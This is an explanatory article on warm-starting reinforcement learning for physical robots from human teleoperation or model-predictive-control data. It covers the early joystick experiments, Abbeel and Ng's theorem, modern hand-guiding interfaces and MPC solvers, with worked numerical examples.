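# Warm-starting reinforcement learning on physical robots with human or model-predictive-control data

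## What does it mean to warm-start reinforcement learning on a robot?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that earned more reward. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) observes that in most existing robot systems, all the learning happens before deployment, in a simulator or on a fixed set of demonstrations. Warm-starting belongs to the rarer case in which the physical robot keeps learning from its own actions. That learning starts from earlier data, or from a policy, value function or model built from them, instead of from random initialisation.

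*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference* (Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes a small remote-controlled car that has to park. The car must spin through 180 degrees and stop about two metres away, which usually makes it drift. Thirty times a second, a computer reads the car's position and speed from a motion-capture system and sends back a steering and a throttle command. At a cold start, those commands are arbitrary. When the learner had no prior knowledge, the real car did not move in its first attempt and drove away from the target in its tenth. Each attempt lasted 100 steps, a little over three seconds, and the whole run allowed only 20 attempts.

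Suppose a person first drives the car for five minutes. The driver brakes late and overshoots, but occasionally parks in the right place. At 30 readings a second, the drive produces a log of 9,000 examples of how the car responds to commands, and the learner starts from that log. Rothfuss and colleagues used a crude physics simulator instead of a driving log, but their result shows how much a head start can help. Their car came close to the target on its first attempt and parked almost perfectly on its tenth.

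The log, or seed data, is the set of trajectories recorded before the learner takes control. The guide controller drives the robot during the recording and can be a person, a scripted controller, an earlier policy or a model predictive controller. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to optimise a short sequence of future actions, applies the first action, then plans again. In the online phase, the learner acts on the robot and updates from the results. Early mobile-robot experiments already had these two phases, with a person at a joystick in the first.

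### The basic terms

The state is the information about the robot and its surroundings that the learner receives at one instant. For the parking car it contains position, orientation and velocities. A command takes about 80 milliseconds to reach the wheels, so Rothfuss and colleagues also put the last three commands into the state. The action is a pair of numbers, steering and throttle. The reward is one number that arrives after each action. As and colleagues, who park a similar car at 60 commands a second in episodes of 250 steps, use this reward:

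r_t = (d_{t−1} − d_t) + 1[d_t ≤ 0.3 m] − λ_c‖a_t‖ − λ_l‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖²

Here d is the distance to the goal in metres and a is the action. The first term rewards progress toward the goal. The bracketed term adds one point for every step the car spends within 30 centimetres of the goal. The last two terms penalize large commands and abrupt changes of command, weighted by λ_c and λ_l.

The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each later reward multiplied by one more factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Many robot learners use two neural networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates Q. Training moves the actor towards actions with higher estimated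 Q, so errors in the critic's estimates cause driving errors.

A transition is one step of experience, (s, a, r, s′), consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The replay buffer stores transitions, and the training program draws batches from it. Off-policy methods can use transitions that a different policy produced, so they can learn from a person's driving. On-policy methods train only on data from the current policy and discard the rest. Behaviour cloning is simpler than either, because it uses supervised learning to train a policy to reproduce the recorded actions and needs no reward.

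### One critic update, with numbers

The critic learns by comparing its estimate with a target one step ahead:

y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

If the car moves from 1.50 to 1.45 metres from the goal, the reward r is 0.05, ignoring the two penalties. This example uses γ = 0.9, which is lower than usual, to keep the arithmetic short. In the new state s′, the actor proposes an action a′, and the critic's estimate for that pair is 4.0. The target is therefore 0.05 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.65. If the current estimate Q(s, a) is 3.0, it is 0.65 below the target, and an update that closes a tenth of the gap raises it to 3.065. As and colleagues minimise half the squared gap, averaged over transitions from the buffer. They compute the target with a slowly changing copy of the critic so that it does not jump with every update.

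The same formula explains why a few successful parkings in the log are so valuable. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, and one recorded transition takes the car from 0.34 to 0.29 metres, across the 30-centimetre line. Its reward, and therefore its target, is 0.05 + 1 = 1.05. Once the critic has learned this value, and provided the actor would repeat the driver's action, the transition just before it gets the target 0.05 + 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.995, and the one before that about 0.95. The bonus spreads backwards through the log in this way, one transition at a time, but only if at least one transition in the buffer crosses the line.

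But the current actor chooses the action a′, and the log may contain nothing like it. Q(s′, a′) is then an extrapolation, which is one cause of the drop in performance that can follow the switch to online learning.

### Why a real robot is different

In a simulator, a cold start mostly takes computing time. In one study, As and colleagues trained a walking policy for a four-legged robot in 8,192 simulated environments at once. A real robot produces only one second of data per second. Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus write in *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary off-policy learning takes about a million iterations on standard simulated walking and running tasks. If each iteration took one control step, the 60-hertz car would have to drive for more than four and a half hours without a pause, and a robot arm at 10 hertz would need about 28 hours.

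Training on a robot involves pauses. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a pair of real robot arms to install a car dashboard, starting from 20 demonstrations. The training used 36,000 transitions at 10 hertz, or an hour of motion. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so there were at least 180 of them, and a person reset the scene by hand between episodes. Computation adds to the delay because gradient updates usually take longer than a control cycle. As and colleagues therefore let the robot finish an episode before running 1,250 critic updates.

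Wexler and colleagues also point out that heavy exploration with uncertain actions wears a robot out and can endanger its surroundings. A simulated car can be reset after a crash, but a real one may be left with a bent axle and different steering, or be beyond repair. These constraints keep the number of trials low. In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) taught a real car a parking manoeuvre in 20 episodes and counted that as a success of their exploration method. Ten episodes of aimless driving would use up half of that total.

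In *Learning from Demonstrations for Real World Reinforcement Learning*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) argued for warm starts because deep reinforcement learning typically performs very poorly for millions of steps before it performs well, which is tolerable only in a simulator. Accurate simulators are scarce, but most real systems have records of an earlier controller, human or machine, performing reasonably well. Their tests used Atari games, so the results support the argument about learning but provide no evidence about wear or breakage.

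### What seed data can supply

"Warm start" has several meanings. Wexler and colleagues use it for a pretrained policy, while As and colleagues use it for a few episodes that fill the buffer before the first update. We can distinguish these uses by which of five parts of the learner the earlier data go into.

- Transitions in the replay buffer. The critic trains on them alongside the robot's own experience. *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL* (2026) replaces half the transitions in the buffer with expert data from an MPC controller early in training, and phases them out once the learner succeeds often enough. As and colleagues filled their car's buffer with 1,250 transitions from a simulation-trained policy, about 21 seconds of driving.
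- An initial policy, usually from behaviour cloning or from an earlier training run. The robot's first actions then come from something that already works moderately well.
- An initial critic. This is easy to forget, since a copied policy can drive the robot without one. In simulated tests, Wexler and colleagues found a milder early drop when they loaded the old critic or the old buffer along with the policy than when they loaded the policy alone.
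- A dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Canales, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision at Speed*, needed one for an 11.5-ton hydraulic excavator, because their controller plans through a learned model and the model can only come from data. They broke the circle with scripted commands: bounded sine waves with random periods and phases, sent to the valves before the planner took over. *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026) likewise began its real-world data with 11 minutes of predefined manoeuvres on a full-size race car, such as full-throttle acceleration and driving in circles.
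- A safe set, meaning a set of states from which the robot is known or estimated to be able to stay within its constraints. This takes more than a list of places where nothing went wrong. Half a metre from a wall is fine at walking pace and too late at full throttle, so the set has to include speed, and it presupposes a controller that can still brake from there.

One log can be used in several of these ways. *Vision-Based Autonomous Car Racing Using Deep Imitative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used a person's remote driving to train both a dynamics model and a policy, and then refined the two together. The excavator's sine waves are good seed data for a model because they show how the joints respond to many different commands, but they would be useless for behaviour cloning, which would only teach the excavator to copy the sine waves.

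A demonstration can also define the task. In *FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues, 2023), a user drove a small car slowly around a course once to set the route. The car then learned to drive it fast in under 20 minutes of online training.

### Three meanings of "safe"

The claim that a warm start makes learning safer can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

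Even the weakest claim, that the guide controller collected the seed data safely, needs checking. The driver in *Vision-Based Autonomous Car Racing Using Deep Imitative Reinforcement Learning* had instructions to go fast and safely, but the car still occasionally hit the fence or an obstacle. The researchers deliberately kept those crashes in the dataset as useful training signals. Canales and colleagues relied instead on a software barrier, which suppressed any part of a command that would push a joint beyond its permitted range while the sine waves ran.

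A stronger claim is that the learner's first actions resemble the seed data. If the person drove gently and the policy copies the person, the first online episodes should be gentle too. This is probably what most people mean when they call a warm start safe. The resemblance is only likely, and it becomes less likely once the robot reaches a state the driver never visited, and with each update that moves the policy away from the driver's habits.

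The strongest claim is that something enforces a constraint, whatever the learner proposes. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this with a fallback policy, a cautious policy that takes over when the learner's action looks too risky. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the total discounted cost must stay below a budget d. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come if the fallback policy drives from the next step on:

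(cost so far) + γ^t Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d

If the inequality holds, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy acts. The paper proves that, with high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes that the fallback policy is safe from the start, that the dynamics are smooth, and that the learned model's error estimates are right.

In five training runs on a real race car, the method stayed within its budget and ended with roughly twice the reward of the policy it started from. The budget limits expected cost, and the cost of hitting an obstacle grows with the car's kinetic energy, so a car can touch an obstacle lightly and still count as "safe". Seed data can also be used to train the fallback policy. In a further experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained it on 25,000 recorded transitions, about ten minutes of real driving.

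A robot's early movements can also be limited without skilled demonstrations. The excavator's initial data demonstrated no skill, so its first planned movements had no competent driving to imitate. Canales and colleagues kept the joint barrier in place and capped the planner's commands at half their range in the first episode, then raised the cap by a tenth of the range per episode until it reached the full range. Those limits apply regardless of what the learner has learned.

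### Neighbouring ideas

In pure imitation, or behaviour cloning, the robot learns a policy from the recordings and uses it unchanged, whereas a warm start is followed by further learning. Hester and colleagues compared the two on 42 Atari games. The learner that trained on human play and then continued on its own beat pure imitation on 31 games, though it beat the human demonstrator on only six. Compared with a learner that had no demonstrations, it started better on 40 games and had a higher average reward on 27. This advantage was much more dependable at the beginning than over the whole run, which matters on a robot because that is when breakages happen.

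Offline reinforcement learning uses rewards and can in principle improve on its data, but it has no online phase. For example, *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* (2026) fitted a dynamics model to a fixed dataset, froze it, and trained the policy entirely inside it. The main difficulty, according to the review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), is distribution shift, a difference between the states and actions in the data and those that the policy meets when it acts. A warm-started learner faces the same shift when it begins training online. Its advantage over an offline learner is that it can try uncertain actions on the robot and learn from the results, though trying them can be dangerous.

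The last related technique has only its name in common with warm-starting reinforcement learning. An MPC controller solves a new optimisation problem at every control step. Consecutive problems are nearly identical, so engineers often start the solver from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step, and call this warm-starting too. It saves computing time within each fraction-of-a-second control step but doesn't change the robot's model or policy. The two meanings are easy to mix up in papers that combine MPC with learning. For example, the excavator's controller is an MPC planner, but the "warm start" in its published algorithm is the collection of seed data.

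## How did robots first learn from a joystick-driven start?

William Smart and Leslie Kaelbling gave the method its two-phase form around 2000. In the first phase, a person steered a mobile robot with a joystick while a reinforcement learner updated its value function from the driving data. In the second, the learner took over the steering. *Practical Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Spaces* (2000) introduced the underlying algorithm and reported that it learned extremely well when started with a small amount of human-provided data. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (2002) then described the two phases and tested them on two driving tasks.

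Long-Ji Lin had already used example sequences to speed up a real robot's learning in the early 1990s. Lin assembled the sequences by hand, which required detailed knowledge of how the robot moved and its sensors worked, and any mistake in that knowledge ended up in the data. When a person drives the robot with a joystick, the robot records what its sensors and motors do, and the driver doesn't need that knowledge.

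### The pendulum experiments of 1997

A few years before the joystick experiments, Schaal's *Learning From Demonstration* (1997) compared how a demonstration affects different parts of a learner. The main test was a simulated pendulum that starts hanging down and must finish balanced upright. Its motor supplies at most 5 newton metres, too little to lift the pendulum directly, since holding the rod horizontal takes 9.81. The controller must therefore swing the pendulum back and forth to build momentum, but too much momentum carries it past the top.

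Schaal supplied five successful pendulum swing-ups, then let the learner practise in 60-second trials. When he used the demonstrations to train the policy, the learner could pump the pendulum up from the start, but it took as long to learn to balance it at the top as a learner with no demonstrations. Training the value function on them made almost no difference. The value of a state depends on everything that can follow it, and five recordings cover too few of the possibilities. A dynamics model is easier to fit because every recorded step shows which state followed which action.

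Even the model did not help until Schaal changed how the learner used it. He had the learner run five extra practice trials inside its own model after every trial on the simulated pendulum. With a model trained on the demonstrations, the learner then needed only two or three trials to swing the pendulum up and balance it reliably.

Schaal also tested pole balancing on a real robot arm. Instead of steering the arm, a person balanced a pole in front of its cameras for 30 seconds, and Schaal used the recording to train a model of how the pole moves. Without the demonstration, the arm needed 10 to 20 trials before it could reliably balance the pole for more than a minute. With it, the arm needed only one, even with different poles and with demonstrations by anyone in the laboratory. Copying the person's policy would have been riskier. People balance a pole partly using internal information that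 a camera cannot record, and the images reached the controller about 120 milliseconds late, so a copied policy could easily drop the pole.

Atkeson and Schaal (1997), in *Robot learning from demonstration*, tested the pendulum swing-up task on a real robot arm and found that mimicking the demonstrated motion did not accomplish it. Their robot learned a reward function from the demonstration and a model from its repeated attempts, and used both to plan.

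Smart and Kaelbling used their seed data to train the value function, although Schaal had found little benefit in doing so. The rewards probably explain much of the difference. Schaal's pendulum received an informative reward at every instant, so the learner never had to search for one, whereas Smart and Kaelbling's robot received no reward until it reached its goal.

### Two phases of learning

The robot had wheels and a laser range-finder. A fixed rule set its forward speed, and the learner chose only how fast to turn. In the corridor task, reaching the far end earned a reward of 10 and everything else earned zero. This reward is easy to specify, but until the robot first reaches the end, every update leaves the value function unchanged. To see how long that might take, Smart and Kaelbling simulated a robot that turned at random in a 10-metre corridor. Even with the most favourable limit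 on its turning speed, the simulated robot took slightly over two hours to reach the end once.

Their remedy worked as follows.

1. A person with a joystick, or a simple control program, drives the robot. The learner has no influence on the motion and only receives each transition (s, a, r, s′).
2. The learner moves its estimate Q(s, a) a fifth of the way towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in the next state.
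3. After a number of runs, the learner takes control. It usually chooses the turning rate with the highest estimated value, occasionally adds a small random change, and keeps updating by the same rule.

*Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (Smart, 2002), the doctoral thesis behind this work, adds a way to learn more from each drive. Value normally spreads backwards one transition per pass, so a route of n steps needs at least n passes before the goal affects the value of the starting point. Smart's program stored the transitions until a reward arrived, then processed them in reverse order, so the reward affected the starting point's value after a single pass.

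The driver need not be good because the target includes a maximum. Suppose a driver makes two runs down the corridor, each 100 steps long. One wobbles through the first half in 60 steps and goes straight through the second in 40, and the other does the reverse. With γ = 0.99, the value at the start of either run is 10 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 3.7. If the runs pass through the same state in the middle, the maximum there selects the better continuation. This joins the two straight halves into an 80-step route that nobody drove, with a starting value of about 4.5.

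The driver can take a clumsy route but has to reach a reward or a penalty, because otherwise every value stays at zero. Smart's claim that the supplied policy can be "arbitrarily bad and still be useful" is therefore too strong as it stands. Smart also expects the policy to keep the robot from harm.

The right moment for the handover is hard to determine because nobody knows the true values to check the estimates against. Agreement with the driver isn't a useful test either, since the driver may be bad. Smart left the choice to the programmer.

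### Limiting extrapolation

A bad value estimate matters more once it steers the robot. Smart and Kaelbling's algorithm, called Hedger, stores the state-action pairs it has met along with their estimated values. To estimate the value of a new pair, it finds the nearest stored pairs and fits a linear function to them, giving closer ones more weight. A fit like this can be accurate among its data points and wildly wrong just beyond them, so Hedger first tests whether the new pair x lies inside an ellipse around the stored ones:

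xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x ≤ max v_i

The rows of X are the nearby stored pairs, and v_i is the left-hand side computed for the i-th of them. When each point is a single number measured from the centre of the data, x fails the test only if it lies further from the centre than every stored point. If the driver had turned at between −0.3 and 0.3 radians per second in some part of the corridor, a turn of 0.9 there would fail the test.

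When a pair fails the test, Hedger returns a default value meaning "don't know" or, in the version Smart and Kaelbling ran on the robot, a weighted average of the nearby values. An average cannot exceed the highest of those values, so extrapolation alone cannot give an untried action an extremely high value.

Hedger also rejects any estimate above the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. For the corridor that limit is 1,000, but the reward comes only once, so the true values cannot exceed 10 and the check catches only gross errors. The ellipse test is also imperfect, because when the data form a C shape, it accepts points in the empty middle.

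Smart tested these checks on a simulated car that must reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. On average across many versions of the algorithm, the checks significantly improved the total reward, the number of steps to the goal and the share of successful runs.

If the guide controller was a program, Smart also proposed keeping it running after the handover and consulting it whenever the learner answered "don't know". Its action might not be the best, but it should be safe. The fallback policy that Wendl and colleagues tested on a race car has the same role, but uses an explicit cost budget instead of the ellipse.

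### The corridor and the obstacle

Smart and Kaelbling paused the robot's learning after every five training runs to test it from ten fixed starting positions. In one corridor, a simple steering program drove the robot during the guided phase, using a different steering strength on each run to vary the data. After 30 guided runs, the learned policy reached the end in significantly fewer steps than the program's best run. It got worse just after taking over from the program, then improved. After 35 runs under its own control, its performance was not significantly different from the best that one of the researchers could do with the joystick.

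In a second, longer corridor, a person drove the guided runs "quite sloppily". The robot still needed fewer guided runs and improved faster during that phase. Smart and Kaelbling's explanation is that a person's driving varies more than a program's and so covers more situations. The final policy again matched the researcher's best driving in tests from ten starting positions, though these were too few to reveal a small difference.

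The obstacle task was harder because no walls guided the robot towards its goal. The robot started about three metres away, with one obstacle in the area, and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and zero otherwise. It needed 15 joystick drives before it could reach the goal even once by itself. Soon afterwards it could reach the goal from all ten test positions, and by the end its routes were about as short as the researchers' own.

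Training took about two hours for each task. For comparison, Smart and Kaelbling simulated a robot that had no seed data and steered at random, with the same kind of goal and no obstacle. From three metres, only 18.7% of the runs reached the goal within a week of simulated time. The successful runs took six and a half hours on average, longer than the real robot's battery lasted. Random steering is a weak baseline, as Smart and Kaelbling partly concede, and a better exploration strategy would narrow the gap. Still, the comparison shows why a robot with such sparse rewards can hardly learn without seed data.

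The drop after the handover appeared in all of these experiments. Smart and Kaelbling's explanation is that the robot encounters more unfamiliar situations when the learner drives than it did in the guided runs, and the value function needs time to learn from them. They measured successful runs and steps to the goal but did not report the number of collisions during training, so their results are better evidence about learning speed than about safety.

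Smart ran the same algorithm on a simulated car with and without human example drives, which gives a cleaner comparison. The examples gave a significant advantage until about the 300th run after the handover, then the difference faded. Results also varied less between repetitions with examples, because a learner without them had to find the goal by luck.

### Abbeel and Ng's theorem

None of this work came with a guarantee. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one for a different kind of learner, which fits a dynamics model and plans with it. Their motivation was an autonomous helicopter. The learning algorithms with the best guarantees at the time deliberately steered towards states that their models predicted poorly, and for a helicopter those include the states that lead to a crash. Abbeel and Ng proposed a loop with no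 deliberate exploration:

1. A teacher performs the task several times. The program records the trajectories and the average total reward.
2. The program fits a dynamics model to all the data so far and computes a policy that is nearly optimal in that model.
3. The robot tries the policy several times. If its average reward is close enough to the teacher's, the loop ends. Otherwise the new trajectories join the data and the program returns to step 2.

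The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and continuous systems of the form

x_{t+1} = Aφ(x_t) + Bu_t + w_t

where x is the state, u the action and w random noise. The function φ is known and may be nonlinear, while the program has to learn the matrices A and B. The reward function must also be known. Write U(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over one trial, and π_T for the teacher's policy. For any tolerance α and any failure probability δ, given enough demonstrations and enough test runs per policy, the loop ends with a policy that satisfies

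U(π) ≥ U(π_T) − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

A learner that starts from demonstrations can do without exploration. Greedy learning normally gets stuck when the model underestimates a good policy, because the robot never tries it and the error stays. Demonstrations prevent this by making the model accurate about at least one decent policy, the teacher's. The planner could always choose that policy, so any other policy it chooses must look at least about as good in the model. If the chosen policy then does clearly worse in reality, the model overestimated it, and the robot must have passed through states and actions that the model predicts badly. Each such failure provides the data needed to correct part of the model, so the number of failures is limited.

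Abbeel and Ng note that even bad demonstrations can be enough if they visit the good parts of the state space and so make the model accurate for at least one good policy.

The polynomial bound is too large to help anyone decide how many demonstrations to collect. For finite systems, the proof requires at least 4096|S|³|A|H⁵R³/α³ demonstrations, times a logarithmic factor, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in a trial, R is the largest reward and α is the tolerance. With ten states, two actions, ten steps, a largest reward of 1 and a tolerance of 1, this already exceeds 800 billion. The formula gives a sufficient number, and real systems may need far fewer.

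The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any particular trial is safe. It bounds the expected reward of the final policy, but the robot must first run several trials of each earlier policy, all of which failed to match the teacher. The proof also assumes that every trial can start afresh, which is impossible once the helicopter is wrecked. Abbeel and Ng believed that policies aimed at reward "tend to be more benign" than exploratory ones, and reported that none of the many dozens they had flown ever deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth. This experience is useful but separate from the proof. Their first crash occurred under manual control, when a human pilot exploring the helicopter's limits pushed the sticks through their extreme ranges and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

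### What deep learning kept and changed

Later deep methods kept the basic sequence, including the one that trained robot arms to install dashboards. The excavator's controller still plans with a learned model, as Abbeel and Ng's does.

The value function changed most. Deep methods replaced Hedger's stored points with neural networks, which can handle camera images and many joints. But an ordinary network returns a value for any state and action, however far they are from the data, and has no built-in way to indicate that the value is unreliable. Hedger also searched numerically for the best turning rate. That is practical for one number but slow for a whole arm, so many later systems train an actor to propose the action instead.

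Smart's program discarded each transition after processing it. Modern learners usually keep the seed data in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, an idea Lin's robot had already used. Many also train the initial policy to copy the demonstrations, which Smart and Kaelbling deliberately avoided. With copying, a sloppy driver does more harm than in the corridor, because the robot starts out with the driver's habits.

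## How are the first trajectories collected today?

A joystick was enough for Smart and Kaelbling's robot because the learner controlled only one number, the turning rate. A robot arm needs six numbers just to place its gripper, three for position and three for orientation, and a hand with fingers needs many more. Today's first trajectories therefore come either from people using input devices with more degrees of freedom or from programs that compute the commands. In both cases the log must pair each change of state with the action that caused it, and it is easy to record the wrong action.

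### Interfaces for people

Joysticks and gamepads still suit cars and other wheeled robots. For arms, operators often use a 3D mouse, a knob they can push, pull and twist in six directions. The method that trained the dashboard-installing arms uses one. The output of these devices converts directly into the learner's actions, but the operator can't feel the gripper touch an object and has to judge contact by eye.

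Virtual reality can let an operator control more joints. A headset tracks the operator's hands, and an inverse kinematics program computes the joint angles that would put the robot's hands in the same place. MANUS, a maker of motion-capture gloves, describes a study in which five operators controlled a two-armed robot with 56 degrees of freedom for 75 hours in a physics simulator. The simulator let them reset objects quickly, but it also means that every contact in the data is simulated. Human and robot hands also have different proportions, so a grip that works for one may not work for the other.

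In hand-guiding, or kinesthetic teaching, a teacher takes hold of the robot and moves it. The teacher can feel contact and can only show poses that the robot can reach. Robohub's *Dexterous manipulation with reinforcement learning* describes real robot hands that learned to turn a valve and to flip an object. Teachers recorded demonstrations by moving the robot's fingers by hand, and these demonstrations cut the training time for each task to less than four hours.

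When a person guides a robot arm by hand, the recording contains motion but no commands, unlike a joystick log. The program has to work out afterwards which action would have caused the motion, and there may be none if the person moved the arm faster than the policy can.

### When the recorded command and the motion disagree

In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) built a hand-guiding system for a robot arm that inserts parts such as pegs and computer memory modules.

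1. The operator holds down a button, which pauses the policy, and pushes the arm. The robot estimates the push from the torques in its joints.
2. An admittance controller, which turns force into motion, computes how a light object in thick syrup would respond to that push.
3. A filter limits the resulting speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The policy's own commands pass through the same filter with the same limits.
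4. A low-level controller turns the filtered motion into motor torques 1,000 times a second. Ten times a second, the program stores the displacement as an action in the learner's format.

The rule in the second step is

Ma = f − Dv

where f is the push, v the velocity, a the acceleration, M a virtual mass of 1 kilogram and D a virtual damping of 100 newton-seconds per metre. Under a steady push the acceleration falls to zero and the velocity settles at f/D, so 5 newtons produce 5 centimetres per second. For the memory module, that is also about the highest speed the filter allows. Pushing harder doesn't move the arm any faster.

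The limits have to apply before the program stores the action. Suppose the policy can move the arm at most 5 millimetres per step, but the operator can drag it 20 millimetres in one step of a tenth of a second. If the program trims the action afterwards, it records a 5-millimetre command followed by a 20-millimetre movement, and the critic learns from a transition that the robot can never reproduce.

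Scaling causes a similar mismatch with a joystick or 3D mouse, because the movement a raw reading stands for depends on the scale. A reading of 0.6 means 6 millimetres per step in the peg task, where full deflection stands for 10 millimetres, but 3 millimetres with the memory module's finer scale.

Arms also lag behind their commands. Johannsmeier and Narang had their arm follow a square path while moving up and down. With the low-level controller from the earlier dashboard work, the average error along one axis was 100 millimetres, against 17 with their own controller. The logged data are still accurate if the operator and the learner both act through the same controller, because the delay is then part of how the robot responds, but they become misleading if the learner later uses a different one. They are also harder to learn from if the state omits commands that haven't yet taken effect,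 which is why the parking car's state included its last three commands.

The operator's hand can also distort the sensor readings. The arm's force estimate cannot distinguish a push by the operator from the resistance of the socket. If the policy received that estimate, it would learn from readings that always included the operator's push, then have to work without it. Johannsmeier and Narang therefore left force out of the policy's observations. The operator also guided the arm from above to keep both hands out of the wrist cameras' view.

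A comparison on the same controller measured the effect of replacing a 3D mouse with hand-guiding. Recording 20 demonstrations took 8% to 22% less time with hand-guiding. For the memory module, it took 182 seconds instead of 219. The operator also intervened 34% to 64% less during later training, but the finished policies were about equally successful and fast. On all four tasks, switching to the better controller while keeping the 3D mouse removed more interventions than the subsequent switch to hand-guiding.

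One trained operator, who knew which system was in use, recorded all the data. Only the memory-module task had repeated runs. Other people may do better with a different device. Johannsmeier and Narang cite a 20-participant study by Dall'Alba and Boriero in which using a gamepad led to shorter trajectories and lower contact forces than hand-guiding, but programming took longer.

### Hesitation and corrections

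People pause, overshoot and try again, partly because they take roughly a fifth of a second to react to what they see. In that time, the gripper can travel 2 centimetres at the peg task's speed limit of 10 centimetres per second, while the hole is only about 2 millimetres wider than the peg. A sensible operator slows down near the hole, looks, nudges the peg sideways and sometimes backs off, so the log includes all of these pauses and corrections.

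Pauses do the most harm in behaviour cloning. If the operator waits above the hole for two seconds, a log recorded at 10 hertz gains 20 examples in which the action to copy is to do nothing. A policy without memory that learns from them may stop above the hole permanently, because its camera image no longer changes.

A critic handles the pause better because it learns from rewards as well as actions. PAKT uses a discount factor of 0.97, so a 20-step pause multiplies the value of the eventual reward by 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54. Once the buffer contains an example of moving straight down, the critic therefore assigns that a higher value than waiting. Corrections can be more useful than a flawless demonstration because they show a misaligned peg and the movement that fixes it, and the learner will probably misalign the peg many times.

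### How MPC chooses an action

Reinhardt, in *RLMPC*, a 2026 tutorial, writes the problem that MPC solves from the current state s as

minimise V̄(x_N) + Σ l(x_k, u_k), summed over k = 0, …, N − 1

subject to x_0 = s, x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) and h(x_k, u_k) ≥ 0

The x_k are predicted states and the u_k are planned actions. The stage cost l penalises undesirable states and actions at each step, and the model f predicts the next state. The constraints h can keep the robot away from a wall or within its motor limits. The horizon N is the number of steps in the plan, and the terminal value V̄ estimates the cost after those steps.

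For example, a gripper might have to move 10 millimetres along a line to reach a socket, moving at most 5 millimetres per step. The model is x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, where x is the remaining distance and u is the commanded displacement. The stage cost is x² + u², the horizon is two steps and the terminal cost is x_2². The best first action would be −6 without the limit, but with it the best plan is −5 followed by −2.5, which should leave the gripper 2.5 millimetres from the socket.

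The controller applies only the −5. Suppose friction leaves the arm 6 millimetres from the socket instead of 5. The controller drops the rest of the old plan, measures the new distance and solves the problem again from there. The new plan begins with −3.6. Because each cycle starts from a fresh measurement, an error in the model does not simply accumulate over the whole movement.

The horizon limits what the controller can take into account. A plan that covers half a second cannot account for the benefit of a detour that helps only after three seconds. A longer horizon takes more computation, but a good terminal value can replace the later steps. Lowrey's *Plan Online, Learn Offline* studies how a learned approximation of the value function can shorten the horizon the planner needs.

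Someone also has to choose the stage cost. Karnchanachari, Iglesia Valls and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Reinforcement Learning For MPC*, note that this often takes an expert, who must balance many penalties to achieve a simple goal. They instead learned a value function from simple goals, including yes-or-no ones, and used it with MPC on a real ground vehicle. Tuning may be easier with current software. *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL* describes its MPC expert as easy to tune in near real time, and Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, set up a controller for simulated walking robots in less than half a day per experiment.

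### Gradient-based and sampling-based solvers

A gradient-based solver starts with a rough plan and improves it using derivatives. A common version approximates the dynamics near the plan as linear and the cost function as quadratic. It works backwards from the last step to find how each action should change, then simulates the new plan and repeats the process. This is efficient when small changes in the action cause small changes in the result, as they usually do for a drone in free flight.

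That assumption fails when a task involves contact. If a finger is a centimetre away from a block, moving it a millimetre closer has no effect on the block, so the derivative doesn't show whether pushing would help. Sampling-based solvers instead simulate many random variations of a plan, without using derivatives, and either keep the one with the lowest cost or average them, giving lower-cost plans more weight. MPPI, a popular method, weights each plan in proportion to exp(−J/λ), where J is the plan's total cost and λ controls how strongly the average favours low-cost plans. With λ = 1, three plans with costs of 1, 2 and 4 receive about 71%, 26% and 4% of the weight. A few of the random plans may touch the block, and the solver can build on them.

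All those simulations have to finish before the next command is due. Dierking and Carvalho (2026), in *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, ran many simulations in parallel on a graphics processor while a real arm pushed a T-shaped block into position. A variant that spread its samples widely did better than MPPI and two other standard methods on tasks that required switching from one way of pushing to another. The main remaining difficulties were sensitivity to contact and limited computation.

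The choice of solver may affect the learner less than the controller. When Xing and colleagues used both types of solver to produce data for a simulated walker, the learning results were nearly identical.

### What "approximate" means

The gripper's model predicted a remaining distance of 5 millimetres, but the true distance was 6. The log contains the measured distance, so its transition from 10 millimetres to 6 under the action −5 is correct information about the real arm. The model influenced which action the robot tried but not the recorded result. An approximate controller can therefore collect accurate data, as long as it runs on the robot and the sensors are accurate.

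If the same controller runs in a simulator that ignores friction, the logged value will be 5 millimetres, and more data from this simulator will repeat the error.

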